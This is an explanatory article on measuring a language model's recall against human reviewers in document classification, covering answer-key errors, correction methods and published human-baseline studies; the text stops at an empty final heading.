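# Comparing a language model's recall with that of human annotators in document classification

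## What is being compared: recall, answer keys and human baselines

Document classification means sorting a collection of texts by whether they bear on a question. Lawyers do this when they search a company's e-mail for documents an opponent has requested, as do medical researchers when they screen thousands of abstracts for the few trials that belong in a review. Large language models can now do this work, and researchers usually test a model by running it on a collection whose relevant items someone has already marked. The model's recall, which medicine calls sensitivity, is the share of those items it finds. If a model finds 88 percent of the relevant documents in such a test and people reading the same collection find 70 percent, the model may be the better reviewer, but the two percentages are not enough to show that it is.

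The law firm Redgrave reported in 2026 that aiR, a generative review tool from the software company Relativity, had reached 88 percent recall on documents from the opioid litigation, against 64 percent for an established process built on an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the firm's data and argued that the figures are not comparable. In the older process, contract lawyers read the documents the tool had selected and made the final decision on each, while nobody filtered aiR's selections. The lawyers, the writer of aiR's instructions and the expert whose labels served as the right answers also had different ideas of what counted as relevant, and the two methods differed in how readily they flagged documents. When both methods did the same task, the older tool had the higher recall: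 64 percent against aiR's 59.5 percent with the lawyers' filter, and 97.2 percent against 88 percent without it.

### Four cells and five measures

Suppose a collection has 1,000 documents, 70 of them relevant. Its prevalence (the share of documents that are relevant, which lawyers call richness) is 7 percent. Each document is either relevant or not, and a reviewer either flags it or sets it aside, so it falls into one of four cells. The table shows the count in each cell for a model, a human reader and a rule that flags every document. The counts are invented, but the precision of the model and of the human reader is taken from the Redgrave figures.

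| | Model | Human reader | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, flagged | 62 | 49 | 70 |
| Relevant, set aside | 8 | 21 | 0 |
| Irrelevant, flagged | 155 | 76 | 930 |
| Irrelevant, set aside | 775 | 854 | 0 |
| Recall | 88.6% | 70.0% | 100% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 39.2% | 7.0% |
| Specificity | 83.3% | 91.8% | 0% |
| Elusion | 1.0% | 2.4% | undefined |

Recall is the share of relevant documents that a reviewer flagged, which for the model was 62 out of 70. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are relevant, 62 out of 217. Specificity is the share of irrelevant documents left unflagged, 775 out of 930. Elusion is the share of unflagged documents that are relevant, 8 out of 783.

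Elusion can be low even when a review misses many of the relevant documents. The human reader missed 21 relevant documents in a pile of 875, an elusion of 2.4 percent, but those 21 were 30 percent of all the relevant documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026; three of the five work at Relativity) warns lawyers not to mistake low elusion for a nearly complete search. In its example, a review of a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant, sets aside 900,000 with an elusion of 5 percent. That pile contains 45,000 relevant documents, so recall is 55 percent.

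When prevalence is low, even a small difference in specificity can also produce many false alarms relative to the number of relevant documents. The model's specificity is 8.5 percentage points lower than the human reader's, which on 930 irrelevant documents means 79 extra false alarms, more than the number of relevant documents in the collection. The model also finds 13 more relevant documents. Whether its results are better overall depends on how the harm of missing a relevant document compares with the time wasted reading an irrelevant one, and recall doesn't measure either of these.

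### Why recall alone ranks nothing

The rule in the last column has perfect recall and requires no reading. Flagging 886 of the 1,000 documents at random would, on average, match the model's recall of 88.6 percent. Recall is therefore evidence of skill only when considered alongside the number of documents the reviewer flagged.

Averages can hide the problem even when precision is reported alongside recall. *Unranked Recall/Precision*, a teaching slide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a hypothetical search system that returns one document for every easy query and 20,000 for every hard one. Precision is near 1 and recall near 0 on the easy queries, while precision is near 0 and recall near 1 on the hard ones. The system averages 0.5 on both measures, which looks respectable, but it is useless for every query.

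A reviewer's operating point is how readily that reviewer flags a document. Changing it trades recall against precision, even if the reviewer's understanding stays the same. aiR's 88 percent recall depends on counting documents graded "marginal" or "error" as flagged. When only "responsive" and "highly responsive" documents were counted, its recall was lower but its selections were closer to the expert's. By Cormack and Grossman's count, aiR and the expert both flagged 42 percent of the documents that either had flagged, compared with 28 percent under the more liberal definition. The older tool's 97.2 percent recall came from an extremely liberal operating point, as it flagged 34,409 of the 45,004 documents.

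Medical screening shows the same pattern. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested open models against four published reviews in 12,360 runs. Average recall was 83.6 percent and average specificity was 36.6 percent, so the models flagged nearly two thirds of the irrelevant records. Flagging 63 percent of all records at random would give 63 percent recall, roughly twenty points less than the models achieved. A lenient setting can still be appropriate. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, a review of treatments for a rare bone disease, the researchers told GPT-4o to keep every study it marked "yes" or "maybe". It kept all 13 studies that the human reviewers selected in the end, along with 96 others, and the extra reading took little work because the field has so few trials.

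Human annotators also have operating points, which differ even among specialists. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026), three retina specialists graded 6,904 photographs of the eye. For age-related macular degeneration, one specialist had a sensitivity of 0.99 and a specificity of 0.92, while another had 0.65 and nearly 1.00. Much of that gap probably reflects where each set the threshold for early disease, so a human baseline taken from one specialist would have depended heavily on which one was chosen.

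One screening method can safely be ranked above another when it finds more of the eligible records and keeps fewer records overall. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reported both recall and the share of records each method kept, which makes some of the comparisons easy. Google's Gemini 3, given abstracts in files of about 100, kept 63 percent of the records and found 77 percent of the eligible ones. A human review lead, a team of four student assistants and two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each kept 42 to 45 percent of the records and found 82 to 83 percent of the eligible ones.

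### Three jobs for people in one test

All of these measures depend on someone deciding which documents are relevant. The resulting labels are the reference standard, or informally the answer key. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Mermel, 2021) quotes the medical definition of a reference standard as "the best available method for establishing the presence or absence of the target condition". That method can still be wrong, so reporting guidance recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth" where labels are uncertain, according to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026). Recall computed against such labels is called apparent recall, and errors in the labels can raise or lower it.

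One person may help make the reference standard, another may serve as the human comparator, whose performance the test measures alongside the model's, and a third may adjudicate by reviewing disputed labels and settling them. Hripcsak and Wilcox (2002), in *Reference standards, judges, and comparison subjects*, drew much the same division for medical software, where experts can supply the answers, judge the system's output directly, or serve as the subjects with whom the system competes. They stressed that these roles are separate and affect a study's design and validity differently. In practice, experts are scarce and one person often fills two of the roles.

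A comparator who also helps to make the reference standard is scored partly against their own labels. If one expert makes the whole standard, that expert's labels score 100 percent by construction. The effect is smaller with a panel. Duggan, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Data Set Labeling*, using the majority vote of six experts on 198 ultrasound clips as the standard. Individual experts matched the standard 85.0 percent of the time on average, and the combined vote of app users matched it 87.9 percent of the time, a difference that chance could explain. When the researchers scored each expert against only the other five, the experts' average fell to 80.8 percent and the crowd's to 87.4 percent, and the crowd's lead became statistically significant. Including the experts' own votes had therefore raised their average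 by about four points. The study measured agreement rather than recall, but the same effect applies to recall. Park and colleagues guarded against it by scoring each specialist against the labels on which the other two agreed.

The gaze study by Figalová and colleagues had a subtler overlap. The review lead screened all 1,131 abstracts as a comparator and later read the 859 full texts alone to decide which studies were eligible. The earlier decisions were hidden during that reading, but the lead may have remembered them or interpreted a vague criterion the same way again. The lead's recall was almost equal to the assistants', so any advantage was too small to stand out, but ruling one out would have required a second assessor.

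Adjudication can bias the comparison in another direction. Suppose the makers of the reference standard recheck every document on which they and the model disagree, and decide that ten of the model's 155 false alarms were relevant and two of its eight misses were not. The collection now has 78 relevant documents, of which the model found 72, so its recall rises from 88.6 to 92.3 percent. If the human reader had flagged none of those twelve documents, human recall falls from 70 to 62.8 percent. Each correction may be right, but a review limited to the model's disagreements with the standard can only bring the standard closer to the model. Nobody gave the human reader's 76 false alarms the same review, or checked the documents on which the model and the standard were both wrong.

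Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a first pass in which the validators cannot see the earlier classification, then a second pass over the conflicts, with a log of every changed label so that readers can compute recall before and after the changes. They also recommend that the person who writes the model's prompt not see the test documents. Otherwise the prompt can pick up one expert's habits, and the model then scores higher for sharing them. Under a guideline for orthopaedic research, *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, researchers should state whether the people who made the reference standard could see the model's output, and whether the human comparators could see the standard or the output.

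### Three claims that one number has to carry

"The model did better than people" may mean that it beat the average person. Supporting that claim requires testing several people on the same items, and the average can still mislead. The three retina specialists had sensitivities of 0.65, 0.94 and 0.99 for macular degeneration, a mean of 0.86. A model at 0.88 would have beaten that mean but done worse than two of the three specialists. The average person's recall can also differ from that of the full human process. If two readers with 70 percent recall both screen every item, and either can keep it, together they would find 91 percent of the relevant items, assuming their misses are independent. Real misses tend to cluster on the same hard documents, so the true figure would be lower, but a model with 88 percent recall might still be no better than the pair.

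A second meaning is that the model can replace one annotator in a group. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon and colleagues, 2025) holds out each annotator in turn and tests whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the held-out one does, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one human label on each item with the model's label and checks that agreement within the panel does not fall by more than a set margin. Both procedures compare the model only with the annotators, so it can pass despite shared errors, where the model and the annotators tend to make the same mistake on the same item.

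*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) compares inexpensive models with reference labels that three stronger models had agreed on unanimously and Haman had then checked. The best inexpensive models matched those labels on 97 to 99 percent of 1,000 synthetic posts about research. This shows that inexpensive models can reproduce the labels of expensive ones on clear cases, and Haman treats high agreement as necessary but not sufficient for replacing human coders.

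The remaining claim is that the model finds the cases that matter. Recall counts every relevant document equally, but a lawsuit may depend on five of the 70. These five are critical items, meaning that leaving out any one of them would change the decision that the classification serves. The human reader in the table could have found all five and missed 21 routine memos, while the model's eight misses could have included three of the five. The table can't rule this out, because 88.6 and 70 percent show only how many documents each reviewer found, not which ones. Reviewers can find different documents even when their recall is equal. In the gaze study, two runs of GPT-5.4 under nominally identical conditions had almost the same recall, yet 29 eligible studies turned up in only one of the two runs.

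### Fixed bars and measured baselines

The 70 percent in the opening example came from people who read the same documents as the model, but often the figure is a fixed bar, meaning a threshold chosen without testing anyone on the collection at hand. It might be 70 percent because earlier studies of human reviewers found about that, or 95 percent because a mistake would be serious. Many lawyers treat a review as complete at 75 or 80 percent recall. Ahmadia and colleagues reject this practice because the stakes differ from case to case, recall leaves out the cost of false alarms, and nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so reviewers have to estimate it from a sample to calculate recall.

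A recall threshold makes sense when it is based on the decision the model will be used for. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, a review that used models to help screen its own literature, Meta's LLaMA 4 Scout reached 80 percent recall on a hand-labelled sample. That would pass a threshold of 70 percent, but the reviewers judged it too low to let the model exclude studies unsupervised, because it would have wrongly excluded one in five eligible studies.

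A system that reaches a target recall on one collection may miss it on another. Park and colleagues tested software whose threshold had been set on separate images to give a sensitivity (recall) of 0.99. On the new photographs, it missed at least 15 of the 436 that two specialists had agreed showed diabetic retinopathy, or about 3.4 percent, when the target allowed for 1 percent.

A human baseline measured on the same items avoids part of this problem. Unusually obscure documents or vague instructions affect both the people and the model, though not necessarily to the same degree. But the baseline also depends on every choice the researchers make about the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for reporting how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and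 how their test differed from the model's. Even on identical documents, a 70 percent figure from tired contract lawyers with an hour's training is a different baseline from the same figure from specialists with unlimited time.

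## How errors in the answer key distort recall

An answer key can omit relevant documents or include irrelevant ones. These errors affect apparent recall differently, and the distortion also depends on whether the reviewer being tested makes the same errors. Most of the theory comes from medicine, where researchers often have to judge a new diagnostic test against an older, unreliable one.

### Apparent recall when errors are independent

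Suppose a collection has 10,000 documents, 500 of them relevant, and the answer key has a recall (Se_R) of 85 percent and a specificity (Sp_R) of 99 percent. The key then lists 425 of the 500 relevant documents and, by mistake, 95 of the 9,500 irrelevant ones. A model's apparent recall is the share of these 520 documents that it flags.

Model A has a true recall (Se) and a specificity (Sp) of 95 percent each. If its errors are independent of the key's, its chance of flagging a relevant document is the same whether or not the key's makers marked it, and the same holds for irrelevant documents. It then flags about 404 of the 425 relevant documents on the key and about 5 of the 95 irrelevant ones. Its apparent recall is 408.5 out of 520, or 78.6 percent, more than 16 points below its true recall.

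Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived the general formula in counts of patients. Dividing by the total number gives it in terms of the prevalence, p:

Apparent recall = [p·Se_R·Se + (1−p)(1−Sp_R)(1−Sp)] / [p·Se_R + (1−p)(1−Sp_R)]

The denominator is the share of the collection marked relevant in the key, which includes relevant documents its makers caught and irrelevant ones they marked by mistake. The first term in the numerator covers relevant documents that both the key's makers and the model caught. The second covers irrelevant documents that both marked by mistake, for which the model gets undeserved credit.

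The formula is easier to read as a weighted average. Let w be the precision of the key, the share of documents on it that are really relevant, which here is 425 out of 520, or 81.7 percent. Then:

Apparent recall = w·Se + (1−w)(1−Sp)

A good model rarely flags irrelevant documents, so nearly every document that the key wrongly marks as relevant counts as a miss. A perfect model would flag none of these 95 documents, and its measured recall would be 81.7 percent. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives an early example in which treating a physician's diagnosis as correct makes a computer's diagnoses appear to contain more errors than they do.

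The relevant documents that the key's makers missed distort recall much less. If the key had no false positives, w would be 1. With independent errors, apparent recall would then equal true recall even if the makers had missed half of the relevant documents, because the ones they found would be a fair sample of them all. Their misses distort precision and specificity instead. Of the 542 documents that Model A appears to have flagged wrongly, 71 are relevant documents missing from the key.

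False positives in the key distort recall most when relevant documents are rare, because there are more irrelevant documents to mislabel and fewer relevant ones to outweigh the mistakes. The table keeps the error rates of the key and of Model A fixed and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Relevant documents on the key | Irrelevant documents on the key | Apparent recall, Model A | Apparent recall, perfect model |
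|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,250 | 50 | 94.0% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 80 | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| 5% | 425 | 95 | 78.6% | 81.7% |
| 1% | 85 | 99 | 46.6% | 46.2% |

At 1 percent prevalence, a key with 99 percent specificity is wrong about more than half of the documents it marks as positive. The perfect model scores slightly lower than Model A, which matches a few of the key's false positives. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* gives an example with 10 percent prevalence, a key with 90 percent recall and specificity, and a classifier with 80 percent of each. For every 1,000 documents, the key contains 90 true positives and 90 false positives, and the classifier's apparent recall is 50 percent instead of 80 percent.

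### A worse model with a higher score

Model B's errors resemble those of the people who made the key. It flags 90 percent of the documents on the key, including those listed by mistake, but only 20 percent of the relevant documents missing from it. Suppose it also flags 5 percent of the irrelevant documents that are not on the key, as Model A does. On the original collection, Model B finds 382.5 of the 425 relevant documents on the key and 15 of the 75 missing ones. Its apparent recall is 90 percent, but its true recall is 397.5 out of 500, or 79.5 percent.

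| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 950 | 953 |
| True recall | 95.0% | 79.5% |
| Apparent recall | 78.6% | 90.0% |
| True precision | 50.0% | 41.7% |
| Apparent precision | 43.0% | 49.1% |

Errors in the answer key reverse the ranking of the two models. Model A finds about 78 more relevant documents than Model B, but its measured recall is 11 points lower. The models flag almost the same number of documents, so a difference in operating point doesn't explain the reversal. Reporting precision doesn't reveal the problem either, because the errors also reverse the precision ranking.

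If Model B had the same true recall and specificity but made its errors independently of the key's makers, its apparent recall would be 66 percent. The other 24 points come from the errors they share. About 15 of those points come from irrelevant documents that both flagged, and about 9 from their tendency to find and miss the same relevant ones.

The second effect can inflate recall even when every item the key marks as positive is truly positive. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference test catches only half of the cases but never gives a false positive, and a new test has a true recall of 80 percent. If the tests' errors are independent, 40 percent of people with the disease test positive on both (0.5 × 0.8), so the new test's apparent recall is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. If the two tests' results have a correlation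 of 0.4 among people with the disease, 48 percent test positive on both, and apparent recall rises to 48 out of 50, or 96 percent.

Dependence between a model's errors and those in the key can also lower the model's measured recall. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the direction of the bias depends on whether the test and the reference tend to err in the same way on the same patients. A model that is better at finding the documents the key's makers missed than the ones they found would score below its true recall.

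### Why a model and the key's makers make the same mistakes

A model's errors can correlate with the answer key's errors even when neither has influenced the other, probably most often because some documents are harder to identify than others. In a price-fixing investigation, a contract titled "price agreement" is easier to spot than a message about lunch with a competitor. If the people who made the key caught mostly obvious documents, a model that also catches mostly obvious documents will appear to have high recall.

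The model and the human annotators may also lack the same information. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* discusses models that look for disease around the root of a tooth in X-rays labelled by dentists who read the same images. Both can miss disease that doesn't show on the X-ray. The review separates three properties of a reference standard: whether it was made without the data given to the model, how accurate it is, and whether it measures what the researchers claim to be measuring. A blinded reading of a three-dimensional scan is independent of the ordinary X-ray, but it still finds only 89 to 91 percent of what tissue samples show. In document classification, an e-mail that reads "go ahead as we discussed" may look irrelevant to both the model and the annotators if they haven't seen the earlier conversation.

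Annotators and a language model can also make the same errors because they were given the same instructions. If a review protocol defines relevance too broadly, both may flag the same irrelevant documents. The model may also have learned common human misreadings from its training data. Hiding the model's output from the annotators therefore removes only one cause of shared error.

### Correcting for known error rates

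When researchers know the key's error rates, they can run the formula backwards. Gart and Buck published a correction in 1966, and Staquet and colleagues later gave an equivalent one. For recall, it works like this:

1. Count the documents the model flagged (950 for Model A) and multiply by the key's specificity (0.99), which gives 940.5.
2. Subtract the documents that the model flagged but the key leaves out (541.5), which leaves 399.
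3. Take the number of documents on the key (520) and subtract 1 percent of the whole collection (100), which leaves 420.
4. Divide 399 by 420 to get 95 percent, Model A's true recall.

The correction works because 99 percent of the irrelevant documents that Model A flags should be absent from the answer key. The subtraction in the second step therefore cancels out the irrelevant documents, leaving a quantity proportional to the number of relevant documents Model A found.

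When prevalence is low, the correction depends heavily on the specificity assumed for the key. Researchers who assumed a specificity of 99.5 percent would calculate a recall of 86 percent for Model A, but at 98.5 percent they would get 107 percent. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which the correction was accurate with independent errors but could give impossible values when prevalence was below 10 percent or above 90 percent. At a prevalence of 1 or 2 percent, some average estimates of recall were in the trillions.

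The same study also tested a formula that it attributed to Brenner, which performed worse than Staquet's method. For a screening test for precancerous cells, Staquet's method raised estimated recall from 65 to 89 percent, while the Brenner formula lowered it to 50 percent. Sherwin thinks the researchers misread Brenner, whose equations predict apparent recall from true recall and were not meant to do the reverse. The formula they printed supports Sherwin's view because it has the same form as the one for apparent recall. Using it as a correction applies the distortion twice, which would lower Model A's recall from 79 to 66 percent.

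Even the correct version of the calculation fails when the model and the answer key share errors. For Model B, it gives a recall of 109 percent, which is impossible and so shows that an assumption has failed. A smaller amount of shared error would give a believable figure that was still too high. When Umemneku Chikere and colleagues simulated correlated errors, every correction they tried performed poorly unless the correlation was close to zero.

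Omurtag and Fenton (2012), in *Assessing Diagnostic Tests*, extended the correction to cases where people interpret both the test and the reference and don't always agree. They applied it to brain recordings that specialists had read first with the patient's medical information and then without it. Their estimate of the second reading's specificity ranged from 64 to 81 percent, depending on how accurate they assumed the first reading was. Their method also assumes that errors in the two readings are independent, which is hard to accept here because both readings used the same recordings, and any flaw in a recording could mislead both specialists.

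*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave an adjustment that uses the same algebra. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, use that adjustment to estimate how many of a language model's answers are right from how many another model accepts. The estimate divides by the gap between the grader's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, so a small gap magnifies sampling error. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 accepted 84 percent of right answers but also 40 percent of wrong ones. On another, only 6 of 56 model pairings would have needed fewer human labels than a simple random check by people, even under ideal conditions.

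### More raters and latent class models

Often nobody knows the key's error rates. Treating the most senior reviewer as always right can bias the estimated error rates of everyone else, as Walter and Irwig point out about senior clinicians. Another option is to combine several raters' judgments.

Suppose three people each have the same 85 percent recall and 99 percent specificity as the original key and make their errors independently. A key based on their majority vote would contain about 470 relevant documents and 3 irrelevant ones. Model A's measured recall would be 94 percent, close to its true recall. If all three made the same errors because they worked from the same flawed instructions, the vote would not correct them.

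The rule for combining labels also affects measured recall. If the key includes every document that either of two such raters marked, it would contain about 489 relevant documents and 189 irrelevant ones, and Model A's score would fall to 70 percent. If it includes only documents that both marked, it would contain 361 relevant documents and about one irrelevant one, and Model A would score 95 percent. So if errors are independent, requiring both raters to agree gives the better estimate of recall, although it leaves out more than a quarter of the relevant documents. In practice, the documents both raters find are likely to be the easier ones, so this key would overstate the recall of a model that finds easy documents.

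Latent class models treat each document's true label as hidden, or latent, and estimate every rater's accuracy without assuming that any rater is correct. Hui and Walter showed that two tests, or raters, are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences. There are then six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and a prevalence for each population. In each population, a table of the four possible combinations of results gives three independent proportions, so the two tables give the six needed. With three raters, one population is enough.

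Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using data on 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 percent of cases. Among 362 patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis, the tests had missed 3.0 and 3.3 percent. The match is encouraging, but the method assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the tests err independently. Hui and Walter considered independence reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but it is harder to assume for two skin tests.

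The Dawid–Skene model, widely used for combining annotators' labels, applies a similar idea to a group of raters. A common way to fit it starts with the majority label for each document and estimates how often each rater disagrees with it. It then recalculates the probable labels, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

This procedure counts shared errors as correct answers. In the reversal example, the key's makers and Model B both mark about 86 irrelevant documents as relevant. If a careful third reader marks them irrelevant, the vote is two to one for the wrong label. The procedure then counts the reader's correct decisions as misses and may give that reader less weight in the next round. Adding more documents doesn't help, because the same pattern repeats across all of them.

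More complex versions allow for correlated errors, but researchers must then choose what kind of correlation to assume. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which models with different assumptions fitted the data well but gave different estimates of recall and specificity. Because the assumptions can change the estimates, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting results from several models with a range of assumptions.

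Olayinka did something similar when estimating how often a pathology model would agree with a future expert about cells in breast tissue. Raw agreement was 55 percent, but the estimates ranged from 41 to 65 percent depending on the assumptions. Comparisons between two methods of collecting the human labels were more stable, except in simulations where the dependence between the AI and the humans differed between the two methods.

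### Re-examining only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis tries to correct the answer key without rechecking every document. Researchers compare the model's labels with the key, send only the disagreements to a better judge, and correct the key where the judge finds it wrong. The method in effect assumes that the key is right wherever the model agrees with it.

The FDA guidance illustrates the problem with an example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. A new test finds 44 of the 51, so its true recall is 86.3 percent. An older, imperfect test gives 44 positive results, 40 of which the new test matches. The tests disagree on nine patients, and a perfect judge sides with the new test on eight of them. Correcting the older test's results for those nine patients makes the new test appear to have found 45 of 46 cases, or 97.8 percent. Because the judge reviewed only the disagreements,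 the corrections leave out six patients with the condition whom both tests missed and one healthy patient who tested positive on both.

As in the adjudication example in the previous section, such corrections can only bring the reference closer to the test's results. The FDA notes that even replacing the judge with a coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the method usually overestimates a test's performance. A legal comparison discussed later raises a related concern, because an expert's labels were re-reviewed in only one direction.

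How much the method distorts recall depends on how many errors the model shares with the original key. If a perfect judge settled all of Model A's disagreements with the key, its measured recall would be 95.8 percent, close to the true 95. Model B's would be 91.9 percent, even further above its true recall of 79.5 percent than before, because the judge would never see the 86 irrelevant documents that both Model B and the key's makers had flagged, or the 60 relevant ones that both had missed. In this example the method restores the models' correct order, but it shows a gap of about 4 points instead of the true 15.5, and even this result requires a judge who makes no mistakes.

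The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate recall and specificity from the disagreements alone, and says that researchers must also check at least some of the agreements. The work required depends on which agreements they check. About 18 percent of the documents that Model B and the key both mark as relevant are irrelevant, so a sample of 100 of those would reveal the problem. But the 60 relevant documents that both missed are spread among nearly 9,000 that both set aside, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain only about three.

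Rechecking every document on the key would take 520 readings here. With the 95 false positives removed, Model A would score 95 percent and Model B 90 percent. This would restore the ranking without using either model's output to choose which documents to check. Model B's score would still be more than ten points too high because it misses the same kinds of documents as the people who made the key, and only a search among the unmarked documents could find those. Some experiments discussed later replace the key altogether.

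### When a higher score means a better model

Suppose researchers score a model and a human comparator against the same key, and the errors of both are independent of the key's. The weighted average then gives a simple relation:

Apparent lead = w × (lead in true recall) + (1−w) × (difference in false-alarm rates)

If the model's measured recall is higher than the human's and it doesn't flag a larger share of the irrelevant documents, its true recall must be higher too. If it does flag a larger share, some of its lead may come from documents the key wrongly marks as relevant, but this effect is small when most of the key is right. In the first table of the previous section, the invented model had 88.6 percent recall against the human reader's 70 percent, and flagged 8.5 percentage points more of the irrelevant documents. If those recall figures had come from a key with 81.7 percent precision,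 the extra flagging would account for about 1.6 points of the apparent 18.6-point lead. The true lead would still be larger, about 21 points, because random errors in the key shrink the measured difference between two reviewers.

The relation holds only when both scores are measured against the same answer key. A score of 88 percent on one collection can't be compared in this way with a human baseline of 70 percent from another, where prevalence and the quality of the key may differ. In the prevalence table, Model A's score ranged from 47 to 94 percent although its ability didn't change.

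A score can also be too high for independent errors to explain. If researchers find that 81.7 percent of the key's entries are right, a model whose errors are independent of the key's would score at most about 83 percent, even if it found every relevant document, provided it flagged irrelevant documents as rarely as Model B does. Model B's score of 90 percent is therefore a sign that it shares errors with the key. A lower score doesn't prove independence, because a model with poor recall can share many of the key's errors and still score below 83 percent.

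Without an assumption about shared errors, researchers can conclude much less from the scores. The earlier review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues includes a correction method that gives upper and lower limits for recall, and a rough version is easy to work out here. The key has 170 errors, because its makers marked 95 irrelevant documents as relevant and missed 75 relevant ones. In the worst case for the model, it flags all 95 irrelevant documents and none of the 75 relevant ones, while the human does the opposite. To be certain that the model found more relevant documents, it would have to flag over 170 more of the documents that the key marks as relevant than the human did, a lead of about 33 points. A lead of 18.6 points is only 97 documents, which is too few to be certain.

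## How much human reviewers find, and where a 70 percent baseline comes from

A human baseline is also a recall figure, so it depends on the answer key just as a model's score does. Published measurements of human recall range from less than 10 percent to 100 percent. The people in these studies differed in skill, but they also did different tasks, and researchers scored them against different answer keys.

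### Searchers who thought they had found 75 percent

The best-known early measurement comes from a lawsuit over a San Francisco commuter train that failed to stop at the end of the line. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron reported on a legal team that had searched about 40,000 documents from the case by keyword. According to Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, skilled paralegals were told to find at least 75 percent of the documents relevant to 51 requests, and they revised their searches until they believed they had. On average they had found 20 percent, and 79 percent of the documents they retrieved were relevant (their precision).

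The main difficulty was vocabulary. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2009) explains that the railway's side wrote about "the unfortunate incident", the victims' side wrote about an "accident" or a "disaster", and some documents mentioned only a "problem". The 20 percent therefore shows how hard it is to guess the right search terms, not how often people overlook a relevant document while reading it. Nobody measured the 75 percent. It was the target people were told to meet, and they then believed the search had met it. Grossman and Cormack cite a later experiment in which most searchers thought they had found 51 to 60 percent of the relevant documents, but average recall was 7 percent.

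### Assessors who read the same documents

In 2000 Ellen Voorhees published a study comparing human relevance judgments on 49 search topics. For each topic, one information retrieval professional wrote the description of what counted as relevant and labelled a set of documents, and two others then labelled the same set. Measured against the first assessor's labels, the second assessor had a recall of 52.8 percent and the third 61.8 percent, both with a precision of about 82 percent.

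Voorhees concluded that 65 percent recall at 65 percent precision was a practical upper bound for a search system, because people agree with one another at about that level. This bound applies to matching another person's labels, not to finding relevant documents. The second and third assessors flagged fewer documents than the first, so some of their "misses" may reflect a narrower view of what was relevant. A system that learned the first assessor's view could exceed the bound without being more careful than the other two.

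### One sample and several recall figures

Roitblat and colleagues had unusually good data on how much the answer key matters. When the US Justice Department examined Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI, 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million documents to decide which ones the department had asked for, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers each reread a random sample of 5,000 documents without being told the earlier decisions. The attorneys had marked 488 of these as relevant.

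The two teams disagreed on 1,487 documents. A senior Verizon litigator, one of the study's three authors, decided which team was right about each. Grossman and Cormack later used the resulting labels as an answer key. The table compares the same decisions by the two teams with three sets of labels. The recall figures in the third row can be calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Team A | Team B |
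|---|---|---|
| Recall against the adjudicated labels | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| Recall against the original attorneys' labels | 48.8% | 53.9% |
| Recall against the other team's labels | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| Documents labelled the same as by the original attorneys | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Documents labelled the same as by the other team | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Team B's recall is 84, 54 or 48 percent, depending on which labels are treated as correct. The adjudicated labels give the highest figures partly because any label the two teams agreed on counted as correct, so a document that both had missed could not lower either team's recall. The original attorneys had marked as relevant 139 documents that neither team flagged. If all 139 were relevant and the other adjudicated labels were right, recall would be 67 percent for Team A and 73 percent for Team B.

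The original review does far worse against the adjudicated labels. Its 225 attorneys had marked 216 of the 955 documents those labels count as relevant, a recall of 23 percent. Few of the attorneys knew much about the case when they started, but they may also have used a narrower definition of what the government wanted. Roitblat and colleagues did not treat any of the labels as the truth. They used the original review as a benchmark because it was what lawyers normally did. The two commercial systems they tested in 2009 had recall of 46 and 53 percent against that benchmark, and they concluded that the systems did about as well as people.

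### The TREC reviewers and what they missed

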